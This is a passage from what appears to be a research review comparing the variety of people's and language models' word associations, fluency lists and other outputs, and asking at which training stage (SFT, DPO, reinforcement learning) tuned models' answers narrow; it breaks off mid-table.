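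Paris-Colombo and colleagues expected the models to take larger steps than people, because earlier network studies described models' associations as more dispersed. They consider their results the opposite of that pattern, but small steps are compatible with long network paths. A model that names every pet before moving on to sea creatures takes mostly small steps, and the same habit separates the two groups in a network based on the order of answers. The models had both smaller steps and a smaller spread than people. Small steps alone don't imply a small spread, because an orderly list can still cover many kinds of animal.

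Raising the temperature did not reliably bring the models closer to people. GPT-4o's steps showed no significant difference from people's at temperatures of 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1, but were smaller at 0.15, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.9. This alternation suggests that temperature had no steady effect on step size. Each setting had only 30 lists, so some of the apparent matches may be differences too small to detect. GPT-4o's spread was below people's at every temperature. Claude matched people's spread only at 0.6, and Gemini did so at most settings between 0.3 and 0.9. No model matched people on all three measures at any temperature.

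### Where the studies agree

The most consistent finding is that separate lists from the same model resemble one another more than lists from different people do. Qiu and colleagues show this most clearly because list lengths in their study were similar. Even the most varied model, Claude at temperature 1, gave fewer than half as many different words as people did, and GPT-4.1 gave only 138 at temperature 1.5. The overlap between ChatGPT 5.2's lists in the Spanish study is consistent with this. GPT-5 had a large vocabulary in the Turkish study, but its lists were two to three times as long as the literate adults', so that result isn't an exception.

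The evidence on network structure is weaker. Longer paths and higher modularity appear in four comparisons that used different models, languages and tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But paths were shorter in two comparisons, and roles, list length or vocabulary could have contributed to the results in most of the others. Higher modularity is somewhat more consistent than longer paths. It appears in every category in the Turkish study, including animals, and Qwen's network is the only counterexample.

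*Lexical organization in humans and large language models* found that advanced learners of Spanish had much the same network structure as native speakers, despite having learned the language differently and had less exposure to it. ChatGPT 5.2 differed from both groups, possibly because human memory has a common structure that the model lacks. However, the model's lists all came from a single source, which alone might explain the difference.

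All of these studies used only finished chat models, so none isolates the effect of tuning. The researchers also disagree about the likely cause. Cınar and colleagues' explanation is that the models learn from text alone, which would be equally true of GPT-5's base model. Paris-Colombo and colleagues suggest that RLHF may contribute, because it trains models to be good assistants rather than to imitate how people search memory, but they did not test a model without RLHF.

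Comparing successive generations of chat models doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either. At a temperature of 0.7, Qiu and colleagues counted 148 different words from GPT-3.5, 128 from GPT-4o and 69 from GPT-4.1. They suggest that newer models may favor consistency and safety over variety. Heavier tuning could have that effect, but these models also differ in their base models and training data, either of which could have reduced the vocabulary.

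## Free association tests of how steep model responses are

A fluency network depends on vocabulary, list length and word order as well as on associations. Free association tests measure something closer to Mednick's idea of steepness. A researcher gives a model the same cue many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how often each response comes first.

### Steepness for a single cue

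Two simple measures of steepness are the most common response's share of all answers and the entropy of the responses. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* gives figures for the cue "beach", which about a hundred people answered once each and three tuned models answered 100 times each.

| Respondent | Share answering "sand" | Different responses | Possible entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
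| People | 47% | 30 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 17 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The entropies are ranges because they depend on how common each of the other responses was. Assuming 100 answers from each source, entropy is lowest if all but one of the other responses occurred only once, and highest if all the others were equally common.

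The two measures can give different results. People and Mistral said "sand" about equally often, but people's other answers were spread over 29 words and Mistral's over 16. Llama said "sand" less often than people did, but its responses were much steeper by entropy because it gave only three other answers. The number of different responses grows with the number of answers collected, so it is only comparable between samples of similar size.

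### The LLM World of Words

*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024) presents a large public collection of such responses from three chat models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku. Each model responded to each cue from the Small World of Words 100 times, giving three responses each time, to match the human data. After cleaning, 11,545 cues remained.

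| Respondent | Different responses to all cues | Different responses per cue (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 101 |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 67 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 36 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 7 |

The last column shows the number of links in each network divided by the number of cues. This slightly underestimates the number of different responses per cue, because a pair such as "dog" and "cat" counts once even if each word prompts the other. Haiku gave only about seven different responses in some 300 answers to a cue, and the minimum possible was three. Llama 3's total is close to the human one, but it includes nonsense. Abramski and colleagues left such responses in the data because they found no reliable way to remove them all. Mistral, for example, often answered "input" or "output", which probably came from the prompt.

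They filtered the data before analysing the networks, keeping only words found in the dictionary database WordNet and dropping every pair that occurred only once. This removed 73% of the links in the human network but only 29% of those in Llama 3's. The human network had about 50% more links than Llama 3's before filtering, but Llama 3's had 72% more than the human one afterwards. Dropping pairs that occur only once is a reasonable way to remove flukes, but it also removes the rare associations that make a person's responses flat in Mednick's sense.

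A network can lose most of these rare associations and still predict some human behaviour well. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor" than after reading an unrelated word. Abramski and colleagues simulated this by letting activation spread through each network from the first word to the second. People had recognised the second word faster when more activation reached it, and the correlation between activation and recognition time was −0.66 for Haiku's network and −0.63 for the human one. The test used only 100 word pairs, so the difference between the two means little, but Haiku's network predicted recognition times about as well as the human one despite its smaller set of responses.

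### Variety and typicality at different temperatures

Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used, which makes the differences between their models hard to interpret. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* therefore collected new responses to 490 of the cues at four temperatures, again with 100 repetitions, and analysed the first response each time.

It also measured typicality, meaning how popular a model's answers are among people. An answer's score is the share of people who gave it minus the average share for all human responses to that cue, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of those shares. For "beach", "sand" would score about 5 and a word that nobody gave would score slightly below 0. A respondent's score is the average over all their answers.

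| Respondent | Different responses per cue at temperature 0.3 | At 1 | At 2 | Typicality at 1 | Typicality at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

People gave 38.4 different responses per cue, and their responses had a typicality of 1.67. No model matched both figures at any temperature. At a temperature of 2, Mistral came close to human variety per cue and used slightly more distinct words than people overall, but its typicality fell to 0.63. Much of the added variety therefore came from words that few or no people associate with the cue.

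Qwen's answers were more typical than people's because the human average includes people who give unusual answers. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would also score above 1.67. Qwen did not always give that answer, however. Its typicality varied widely between cues and was negative for some, where it kept repeating a response that hardly anyone gives.

The study suggests that larger models are more uniform, but it can't show this with three models from three developers, since they also differ in their training. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) doesn't support the pattern among smaller models. It tested eight tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, asking each for five associations to each of 5,000 nouns, 126 times per noun, at a temperature of 0.7. The average number of different words per cue ranged from 14.4 for Gemma-2-9B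 to 31.9 for Rnj-1, which has 8 billion parameters. The largest model, Phi-4, was in between with 20.3. Tuned models can evidently differ by a factor of two under the same conditions, so the steepness of one tuned model's responses is weak evidence about tuning in general.

Steep responses also don't prove that a model lacks other associations, since it may represent relations between words that its free responses rarely reveal. Schiekiera and colleagues compared each model's responses with its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a word. Word similarities based on free associations matched the hidden states less well than similarities based on a second task, in which the model chose the two words most related to the cue from a list of sixteen. They attribute this to the sparse data from free association, where two cues often share few responses.

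### A model against a crowd

Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison using entropy, in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*. They gave 12,281 cues to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They ran each model once for each time a native English speaker had answered a cue, which came to more than a million runs per model. In each run, the model played someone with that speaker's age, gender, education, dialect and location.

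Entropy was 2.86 bits lower for GPT-4o than for people and 2.91 bits lower for Llama. An entropy of *H* bits is equivalent to 2^*H* equally likely responses, so the models' effective number of responses was about a seventh of people's. The small difference between the models may come from their temperatures, which were 1 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

The roles had little effect on steepness. Real people with a bachelor's degree had an entropy 0.31 bits higher than those who had only finished high school. The same change of role raised GPT-4o's entropy by 0.05 bits and did not significantly change Llama's.

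The models' networks were also more clustered than the human one, which may follow from their steeper responses. If a hundred people answer a cue, many of the rare responses have few links to one another, which lowers the cue's clustering coefficient. A model that omits those responses keeps the common ones, which are more likely to be linked. Xiao and colleagues did not measure path length. They found that GPT-4o's network predicted people's judgements of word similarity about as well as the human network did.

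All these comparisons set one model against many people, whose different associations can make the human norms look flat. In a small Slovene study, *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025), people's responses to "mom" included "sleepless" and "granny baking strudel", and their responses to "shot" included "Sarajevo". The person who thought of strudel might give that answer every time. A model's lower entropy therefore shows that its responses vary less than a group's, but not that its associations are steeper than one person's.

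### Images with no usual answer

Common words have common associates, so a model's responses could seem steep only because it has learned the standard answers. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) avoided this by using four inkblots and eight works of abstract art instead of words. Each of 300 people saw four of the images and, for each one, named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that it brought to mind. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct did the same while playing, for example, a Republican, an introvert or a morning person.

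People's answers had higher entropy than either model's at all four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1. Sample size may explain part of the gap, because larger samples contain more rare answers, which tends to raise measured entropy. If the participants divided evenly between two groups, such as introverts and extroverts, each group gave about 600 sets of answers, while a model in one role at one temperature gave 240.

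A second experiment largely avoided this problem. Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini three images with one participant's answers to them, then asked it to predict that person's answers to a fourth. They did this for every participant, so the two sets of answers were similar in number. The model's answers had higher entropy than in the role-playing version, but still much lower entropy than people's. The participants' answers were only in the prompt, so the model itself did not change, although the abstract calls this fine-tuning. Three examples of each person's associations were not enough to make GPT-4o mini's answers as varied as those of a group of people, but the experiment did not test the effect of training on such data.

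### Training on human associations

In *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the word associations of individual participants in the Small World of Words, using the original instructions. They then tested it on cues held back from training and on new, unpublished human data.

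Before this training, people's most common response to a cue typically ranked third among the model's responses, and afterwards it typically ranked first. The trained model's spread of responses to a cue also matched the human data almost as closely as a second sample of people would. Like people, it tended to give short, frequent and concrete words, and its network had the same hubs. Measures from that network predicted how fast people recognise and read out words nearly as well as human norms did.

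De Deyne and colleagues chose the temperature that made the model's responses as varied as people's, so the result doesn't directly show that training flattened the responses. But temperature alone is unlikely to explain the match. In the temperature study, Llama-3.1-8B without the extra training gave less typical responses as their variety approached the human level. Changing the temperature also can't change the ranking of single-token responses. The extra training must have changed which responses the model favours, so that a wider spread included more of what people say.

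This was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the examples came from thousands of people answering the same questions differently. Fine-tuning can therefore make a tuned model's responses more like those of a varied group. In *ALIGN*, Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2025) used both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on American and Chinese word associations. They wanted to teach the models cultural knowledge rather than widen their responses, but the study shows that developers can apply preference training to associations directly.

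### Measuring a base model

To find out whether tuning made the responses steep, researchers would have to compare a tuned model with its base version. *The Grounding Gap* comes closest to doing this. It gave base and tuned versions of two small models the same text to complete, asking for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns. It sorted the properties into four kinds, such as feelings and sensory experiences, and calculated how well the mix of kinds for each noun matched the human mix. The base versions matched people better, with average correlations of 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

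These scores describe the content of the associations, not how steep they are, and they depend heavily on the prompt. The tuned Gemma model scored from 0.27 to 0.37 across different formats and numbers of examples, a wider range than the gap between it and its base version. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the entropy of free word associations in both a base model and its tuned version, although related work has studied the colours that people and models associate with words.

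Such a study could show both versions a plain list of cues and responses, ending with a new cue and a blank. Pairs like "salt: pepper" and "king: queen" would push the models toward obvious answers, and rare responses would push them toward odd ones. Drawing the examples at random from human norms, in proportion to how often people gave them, would avoid favouring either. The researcher should use many such lists and calculate the entropy separately for each, because pooling the answers first would mix variation caused by the lists with the model's own variety.

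With an open model, the researcher can read the probabilities of the next word directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. Xiao and colleagues tried this but gave up because many of the most probable tokens were fragments such as "un" and "ther". Following each fragment until the word ends solves this problem. Suppose that after "beach:" a model gives the token "sun" a probability of 0.20. It then ends the line with a probability of 0.7, adds "screen" with a probability of 0.2 or adds "burn" with a probability of 0.1. The responses "sun", "sunscreen" and "sunburn" therefore have probabilities of 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02. Counting only first tokens would treat them as one response and make the model look steeper than it is.

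If the base version proved flatter, its associations might really be flatter, or its predictions might be spread across many possible writers. The Small World of Words could help separate these explanations, because each participant answered 14 to 18 cues. A researcher could fill some example lists with one participant's answers and others with answers from many. If a base model's entropy is lower with the single-participant lists, part of its variety reflects uncertainty about who is answering.

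## Experiments on base and tuned versions of the same model

### Colours for words

Naming the colour that goes with a word is close to a free association task. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, gave this task to pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters, using 199 words such as "chalk" and "obligation". The models answered with six-digit hex colour codes, whereas people in an earlier study had chosen from 88 colour chips. Everyone answered twice for each word, and 150 runs of each model stood in for 150 people.

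The second answer helps to distinguish variation within each person from differences between people with fixed habits. Murthy and colleagues were interested in the differences between people. Their score for a word is the average, over all respondents, of

|own difference − group difference| / √2

where the own difference is the distance between a respondent's two colours and the group difference is the average distance between colours from different respondents. People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower.

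As written, the formula does not separate the two kinds of variety. Suppose green and red are 100 units apart and each makes up half of all answers, so the group difference is 50. If all respondents pick at random each time, the own difference is 0 for half of them and 100 for the rest, so everyone is 50 away from the group difference. If each respondent has a fixed colour, the own difference is always 0, so everyone is again 50 away, and both groups score 35. A low score may therefore mean only that a model's answers vary little. That is relevant to narrowing, but it isn't evidence that tuning removed distinct points of view. Plots of the average own and group differences avoid this problem. They show the two averages nearly equal for the models in every setting, so there was little sign of distinct respondents before or after preference tuning.

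In another task, people and language models judged which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The words were ten animals and ten American politicians. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that respondents held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The estimates for most language models were lower for both categories, and their answers generally varied no more for politicians than for animals.

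Preference tuning lowered scores on both tasks, with regression coefficients of −0.495 for colours and −0.079 for similarity (both p < 0.001). The similarity coefficient means a drop of about 8 percentage points in the probability of multiple concepts. If the colour coefficient is in score units, the drop is about half a point, which is small compared with the human score of almost 16.

These coefficients describe a comparison between tuned models, as the list of pairs shows.

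| "Non-aligned" version | "Aligned" version | Both usable for colours | Both usable for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Starling | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | Yes | Yes |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | No | Yes |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | No | No |

Murthy and colleagues dropped Llama 2, the only base model, from both tasks because at least 70% of its answers were invalid. They dropped Tulu 2 from the colour task for the same reason. In every remaining pair, both models had already been trained to follow instructions, and Openchat had also gone through some reinforcement learning. The results are therefore evidence about adding preference tuning to a tuned model, not about how base and tuned models differ.

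Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. Different developers fine-tuned Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral from the same base model, so differences in the instruction data could explain part of the result. The same is true of the two Gemma models. The Gemma results also partly contradict the others, since the aligned version showed no loss of variety in the temperature tests on colours or in much of the similarity task. The small p-values come from many words and prompts but only three or four pairs of models.

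Changing the prompt raised the colour scores more than raising the temperature did. Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, including some with their words scrambled, added more variety than telling the model its race, home town and job. Variety that comes from scrambled text is hard to interpret as a sign of flat associations.

### One random number or ten

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) obtained usable answers from a base model. They studied Llama-3.1 at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. Llama-Instruct is the developer's own version. The other three come from Tulu 3, an open training recipe. Tulu-SFT has only supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO adds preference tuning, and Tulu-Full adds reinforcement learning to both.

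Each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. In a uniform distribution, each number would appear about 9% of the time. The base models were fairly close to uniform, although their most common answer was 7. The tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, and Tulu-SFT was the least extreme of the four tuned models. Since the base models already favored 7, tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference, as the sharpening theory predicts. The larger models were further from uniform than the smaller ones in every version, including the base.

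For each tuned 8B model, West and Potts raised the temperature to the lowest of five settings at which next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still further from uniform than the base model's. Sharpening alone could still explain this result, because the entropy is measured over the whole vocabulary. Tokens that aren't numbers can raise it to the base model's level while 7 remains the most likely valid answer.

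The results differed when the models had to give ten numbers in a single answer. The table shows how far the overall frequencies were from uniform.

| Version | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 70B, three of the four tuned versions came closer to uniform than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random numbers from this range include about three repeats on average. The base models' lists also had three repeats most often, while every tuned model's lists most often had none. A list of ten different numbers leaves out only one of the eleven possibilities, so over many such lists the frequencies will be nearly equal whatever the model's favourite number is. The favourites can still affect the order. In lists from Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO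 and Tulu-Full, certain numbers tended to appear in certain positions. This pattern was much weaker for the base model and Tulu-SFT.

Instructions for fluency lists usually rule out repeats, so a model that answers "dog" 90% of the time when asked for one animal can use "dog" only once in a list of twenty. Its lists may look varied even if tuning has made its single answers far more repetitive. A co-occurrence network would hide the change further because it ignores word order. An experimenter who builds fluency networks for a base model and its tuned version should therefore also report the entropy of the first animal in each list. The first animal is like a free association response, and the ban on repeats doesn't affect it.

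### Predictable moves and original poems

West and Potts also tested the models on games in which a predictable player loses. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always chose the move that beats the model's most likely one. In a game of hide and seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The program therefore won about as often as the model chose its most likely option, so its win rate approximately measures steepness.

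| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 33% | 33% | 14% | 14% |
| Base | 48% | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| Tulu-SFT | 51% | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Tulu-DPO | 58% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Tulu-Full | 61% | 56% | 78% | 67% |
| Llama-Instruct | 58% | 67% | 57% | 69% |

The base models were far from random, but every tuned version was much more predictable in hide and seek. The differences in rock paper scissors were smaller. At 70B, Tulu-SFT lost slightly fewer rounds than the base model, but it also won fewer, so its overall score was worse.

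The tuned models' choices were also more concentrated after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show. How concentrated a model's choices are can therefore depend on what came before, so a measurement from one prompt may not describe the model in general.

In the last test, the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full, all at 70B, wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. There was one contest for each topic and criterion, with five poems from each model. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, which would happen about once in eighty times if the three models were equally good. Its coffee poem described caffeine acting on receptors in the brain. The base model won none of the pleasantness contests and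 one of the four preference contests.

Overall preference correlated 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This suggests that preference tuning could unintentionally make a model less original, since the raters whose choices shape the training may reward pleasant poems. With only four topics and twenty poems per model, the evidence is limited.

In the published examples, three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with the line "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two share a different opening line. All five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". No two of the base model's poems on either topic begin with the same word. People compared random pairs from the same set, so some may have marked a Llama-Instruct poem down for originality because they had read another that was almost the same. A poem judged alone might have been rated higher.

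### Counting different answers

Requests for random numbers and hiding places are unusual, but one study found the same narrowing in answers to ordinary questions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1, and Liu grouped similar answers into clusters. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one.

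The method clusters answers by spelling rather than meaning. It lists the pairs of neighbouring characters in each answer and groups two answers if they share at least 40% of all the pairs that occur in either. "The seeds are harmless" and "The seeds are harmful" share about 68% and would be in the same cluster, while two answers with the same meaning but different words could be in different clusters. The difference of almost six clusters therefore measures how much the wording repeats, which is only an indirect measure of how much the ideas repeat.

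The answers were also limited to 40 tokens. In a separate test on 50 questions, the tuned model produced 3.02 clusters with that limit and 8.30 with a 200-token limit. Some of the apparent collapse may therefore come from answers that begin alike and then diverge. But for 8% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's longer answers still fell into one cluster, compared with about 0% for the base model.

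Another pair of models in the same paper shows that the effect of tuning depends heavily on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, Liu counted 9.46 clusters from the base model and 9.31 after the full Tulu 3 training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tulu-Full at 8B, which was highly predictable in the games and far from uniform in the number tests, had the same base model and training recipe. Tuning can evidently make a model's choices among a few options much more predictable while the wording of its longer answers still varies. The two results do not contradict each other, because clusters based on spelling would miss any loss of variety in meaning.

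Grouping answers by meaning can show a much larger difference between base and tuned models. For *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) drew 64 answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and grouped them with an embedding model. For a typical open-ended prompt, such as a request for ideas or creative writing, almost all 64 answers fell into one cluster. The same happened with a larger tuned model from the same family, so small size was not the cause. The base version of the 3B model gave diverse answers.

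Similarity in wording and similarity in meaning can also change in opposite directions. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measures how similar replies in a conversation are to the previous turn. In each of five pairs of Llama and Gemma models, the tuned version's replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than the base version's, but they were closer in wording in only two pairs. The tuned models' replies take smaller steps in meaning, as chat models' lists of animals do compared with people's. Tuning might contribute to both patterns, although a reply can also be closer in meaning because it stays on the subject.

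Whether tuning makes a model's wording more or less varied can depend on the prompts. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base and final models in the branch of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning first. A measure of varied wording fell from 1.16 in the base model to 1.02 in the final model on story prompts, but rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on a set of general instructions.

### Arguments that stayed varied

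*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) found almost no loss of variety in the moral arguments of tuned models. The study compared the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo families. Nair and Wang asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, and about public issues such as crime and automation. GPT-4o separated the arguments and labelled each with values from a list of 301, such as honesty or privacy.

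Nair and Wang measured variety by using the program gzip to compress all of a model's arguments for one value together. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio of original to compressed size means low variety. On public issues, variety stayed about the same or fell slightly after tuning. On everyday dilemmas, it hardly changed for Llama and Gemma and rose slightly for Mistral.

This result is an exception to the general pattern, but it reflects variety across dilemmas rather than variety in the answers to a single dilemma. The arguments for honesty came from many dilemmas, each with its own people and circumstances. A model that gave the same ten arguments whenever it was asked about one dilemma could still score well, because it would write about other things in the next. The measure can also miss repetition in a larger collection, because gzip finds repeated passages only within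 the last 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, so an argument that returns after a longer gap counts as new.

In another test in the same study, Nair and Wang did use repeated answers. They drew ten long answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.9 and checked whether a model's answers ranked the values in the same order. The rankings were generally more consistent after tuning, even though the models used as wide a range of arguments across dilemmas as before. As with the lists of ten numbers, asking for many items in one answer can hide a change in what the model puts first.

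### Different prompts for different versions

All these comparisons are complicated by the fact that base models don't reliably do what a prompt asks. Murthy and colleagues used the same question for every model and had to exclude their only base model because of invalid answers. West and Potts instead adapted the prompts. Llama-Instruct received its usual chat format and a message telling it that it was an expert at following instructions, while the base model received plain text, sometimes with the request reworded. Nearly all answers to the single-number request were valid, so stray text can't explain that result, but the versions differed in prompt as well as training.

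Invalid answers can make a base model look more varied than it is. Suppose a base model is asked a question ten times and gives five proper answers, which fall into two clusters, and five unrelated texts, which each form their own cluster. That makes seven clusters. A tuned model that gives ten proper answers in three clusters would count as less than half as varied, although it gave more distinct proper answers. Liu inspected some of the Qwen base model's answers and describes them as factually meaningful, which suggests that unrelated text was not the main source of its 9.26 clusters.

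*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that base models gave more varied solutions than instruction-tuned ones in the Nemotron, Qwen and Olmo families, with the largest gap in Nemotron and the smallest in Qwen. Much of the base models' variety came from incorrect solutions, which were more diverse than the correct ones. In the tuned models, correct and incorrect solutions were about equally diverse. When a problem has a right answer, a model that produces less variety in its incorrect solutions has not lost useful ideas.

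The usual remedy is to show the base model a few examples of good answers, but the examples change what the experimenter wants to measure. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of open-ended questions. They drew five answers to each question and calculated the share of word stems that two answers had in common.

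| Version | Overlap on controversial questions | Overlap on requests for advice and information |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Base with example answers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chat | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Adding the examples to the base model's prompt, without any training, closed about a third of the gap between the base and chat versions on the controversial questions and more than half of it on the others. An experimenter who used the bare prompt would attribute the whole gap to tuning, while one who used the examples would attribute only the remainder to it. However, the examples may have suppressed variety that the base model would otherwise have shown. The gap may also partly reflect answer length. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412, and longer answers may share more common words whatever they are about.

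Lake and colleagues argue that most of what the chat model left out was irrelevant or unhelpful, and that one of its long answers often covered the useful content of several answers from the base model. On the controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, while the chat model more often presented both. The chat model's answers to the same question were therefore more alike, but each contained more points of view.

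Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their comparison is confounded because the tuned model was also more competent and the base model ran without a chat format. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, left base models out of their comparison of training stages because the special prompts those models need would have confounded it. They found separately that prompting alone can make a base model's metaphors converge. Some of the narrowing in tuned models may therefore come from writing in the role of an assistant, which a tuned model does by default and a base model does only when prompted to.

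## At which training stage the narrowing appears

If tuned models converge partly because they write as assistants, the narrowing may start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which already teaches a model to write that way, and not with preference tuning, as the theory of reward training predicts. Researchers can measure at which stage variety falls by using models with a public copy from every stage.

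### Similar answers after SFT

Fortier and colleagues studied four models from the Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 families. They gave each version 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 times each at a temperature of 1. They used an embedding model to calculate how similar the answers to each request were. Two answers with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
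|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to the convergence. The later stages also hardly changed which requests drew the most uniform answers. The rank correlation across requests was between 0.87 and 0.99 from one stage to the next.

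These similarities are hard to judge without knowing what similarity the embedding model gives to answers that express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimated this with the same embedding model and up to 50 requests from the same collection. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic and a format.

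By this standard, the Tulu models' answers after SFT were hardly more alike than answers with different ideas, and DPO then raised their similarity clearly above that level. Only the Olmo models' answers were well above it after SFT. The comparison is rough because it compares averages with medians, but it suggests that DPO increased similarity in the Tulu models more than "modestly" implies.

Fortier and colleagues left base models out of this comparison, so it can't show whether SFT caused the convergence or the base models already had it.

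### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, did include base models. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible tokens a model chooses between at each step. If answers are *N* tokens long and the distribution over whole answers has an entropy of *H* bits, the branching factor is

*B* = 2^(*H*/*N*)

A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has an entropy of 2*N* bits and a branching factor of 4, while one that gives the same answer every time has a branching factor of 1.

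Tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally had branching factors two to five times lower than their base versions, on tasks from exam questions to stories. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

Stock openings may account for much of that early gap. Suppose a base model writes five-token metaphors and has four equally likely choices at each step, which gives a branching factor of 4. If a tuned model wrote the same metaphors with the same probabilities but put a fixed five-token opening before each one, its branching factor would be 2, although its metaphors would be just as varied. The measure also doesn't account for meaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so two wordings of one idea count as two branches.

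The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Models therefore become more predictable as they build on their own text, so it is risky to compare versions whose answers differ in length.

The stage with the largest effect depended on the model. On a story-writing task, SFT cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13B model, SFT cut it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In a third set of models, from an open RLHF project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, each then lowered it only to 2.17. A variant of DPO that keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest answers avoided part of the loss.

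### How much the training data matters

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a task much closer to verbal fluency. Models had to name one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, in a single word. Each version of a model answered each of 96 prompts 20 times, and one of the prompts just asked for a word. The answers resemble the first word of a fluency list, so this stage comparison is the closest to the missing network experiment.

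The table shows, for three studies, how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage. Parikh measured the entropy of the one-word answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning across 15 tasks in the two main branches of Olmo 3. Liu put 200 questions to Mistral-7B and two tuned versions of it, the second called Zephyr, and counted clusters of similarly spelled answers.

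| Study and model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
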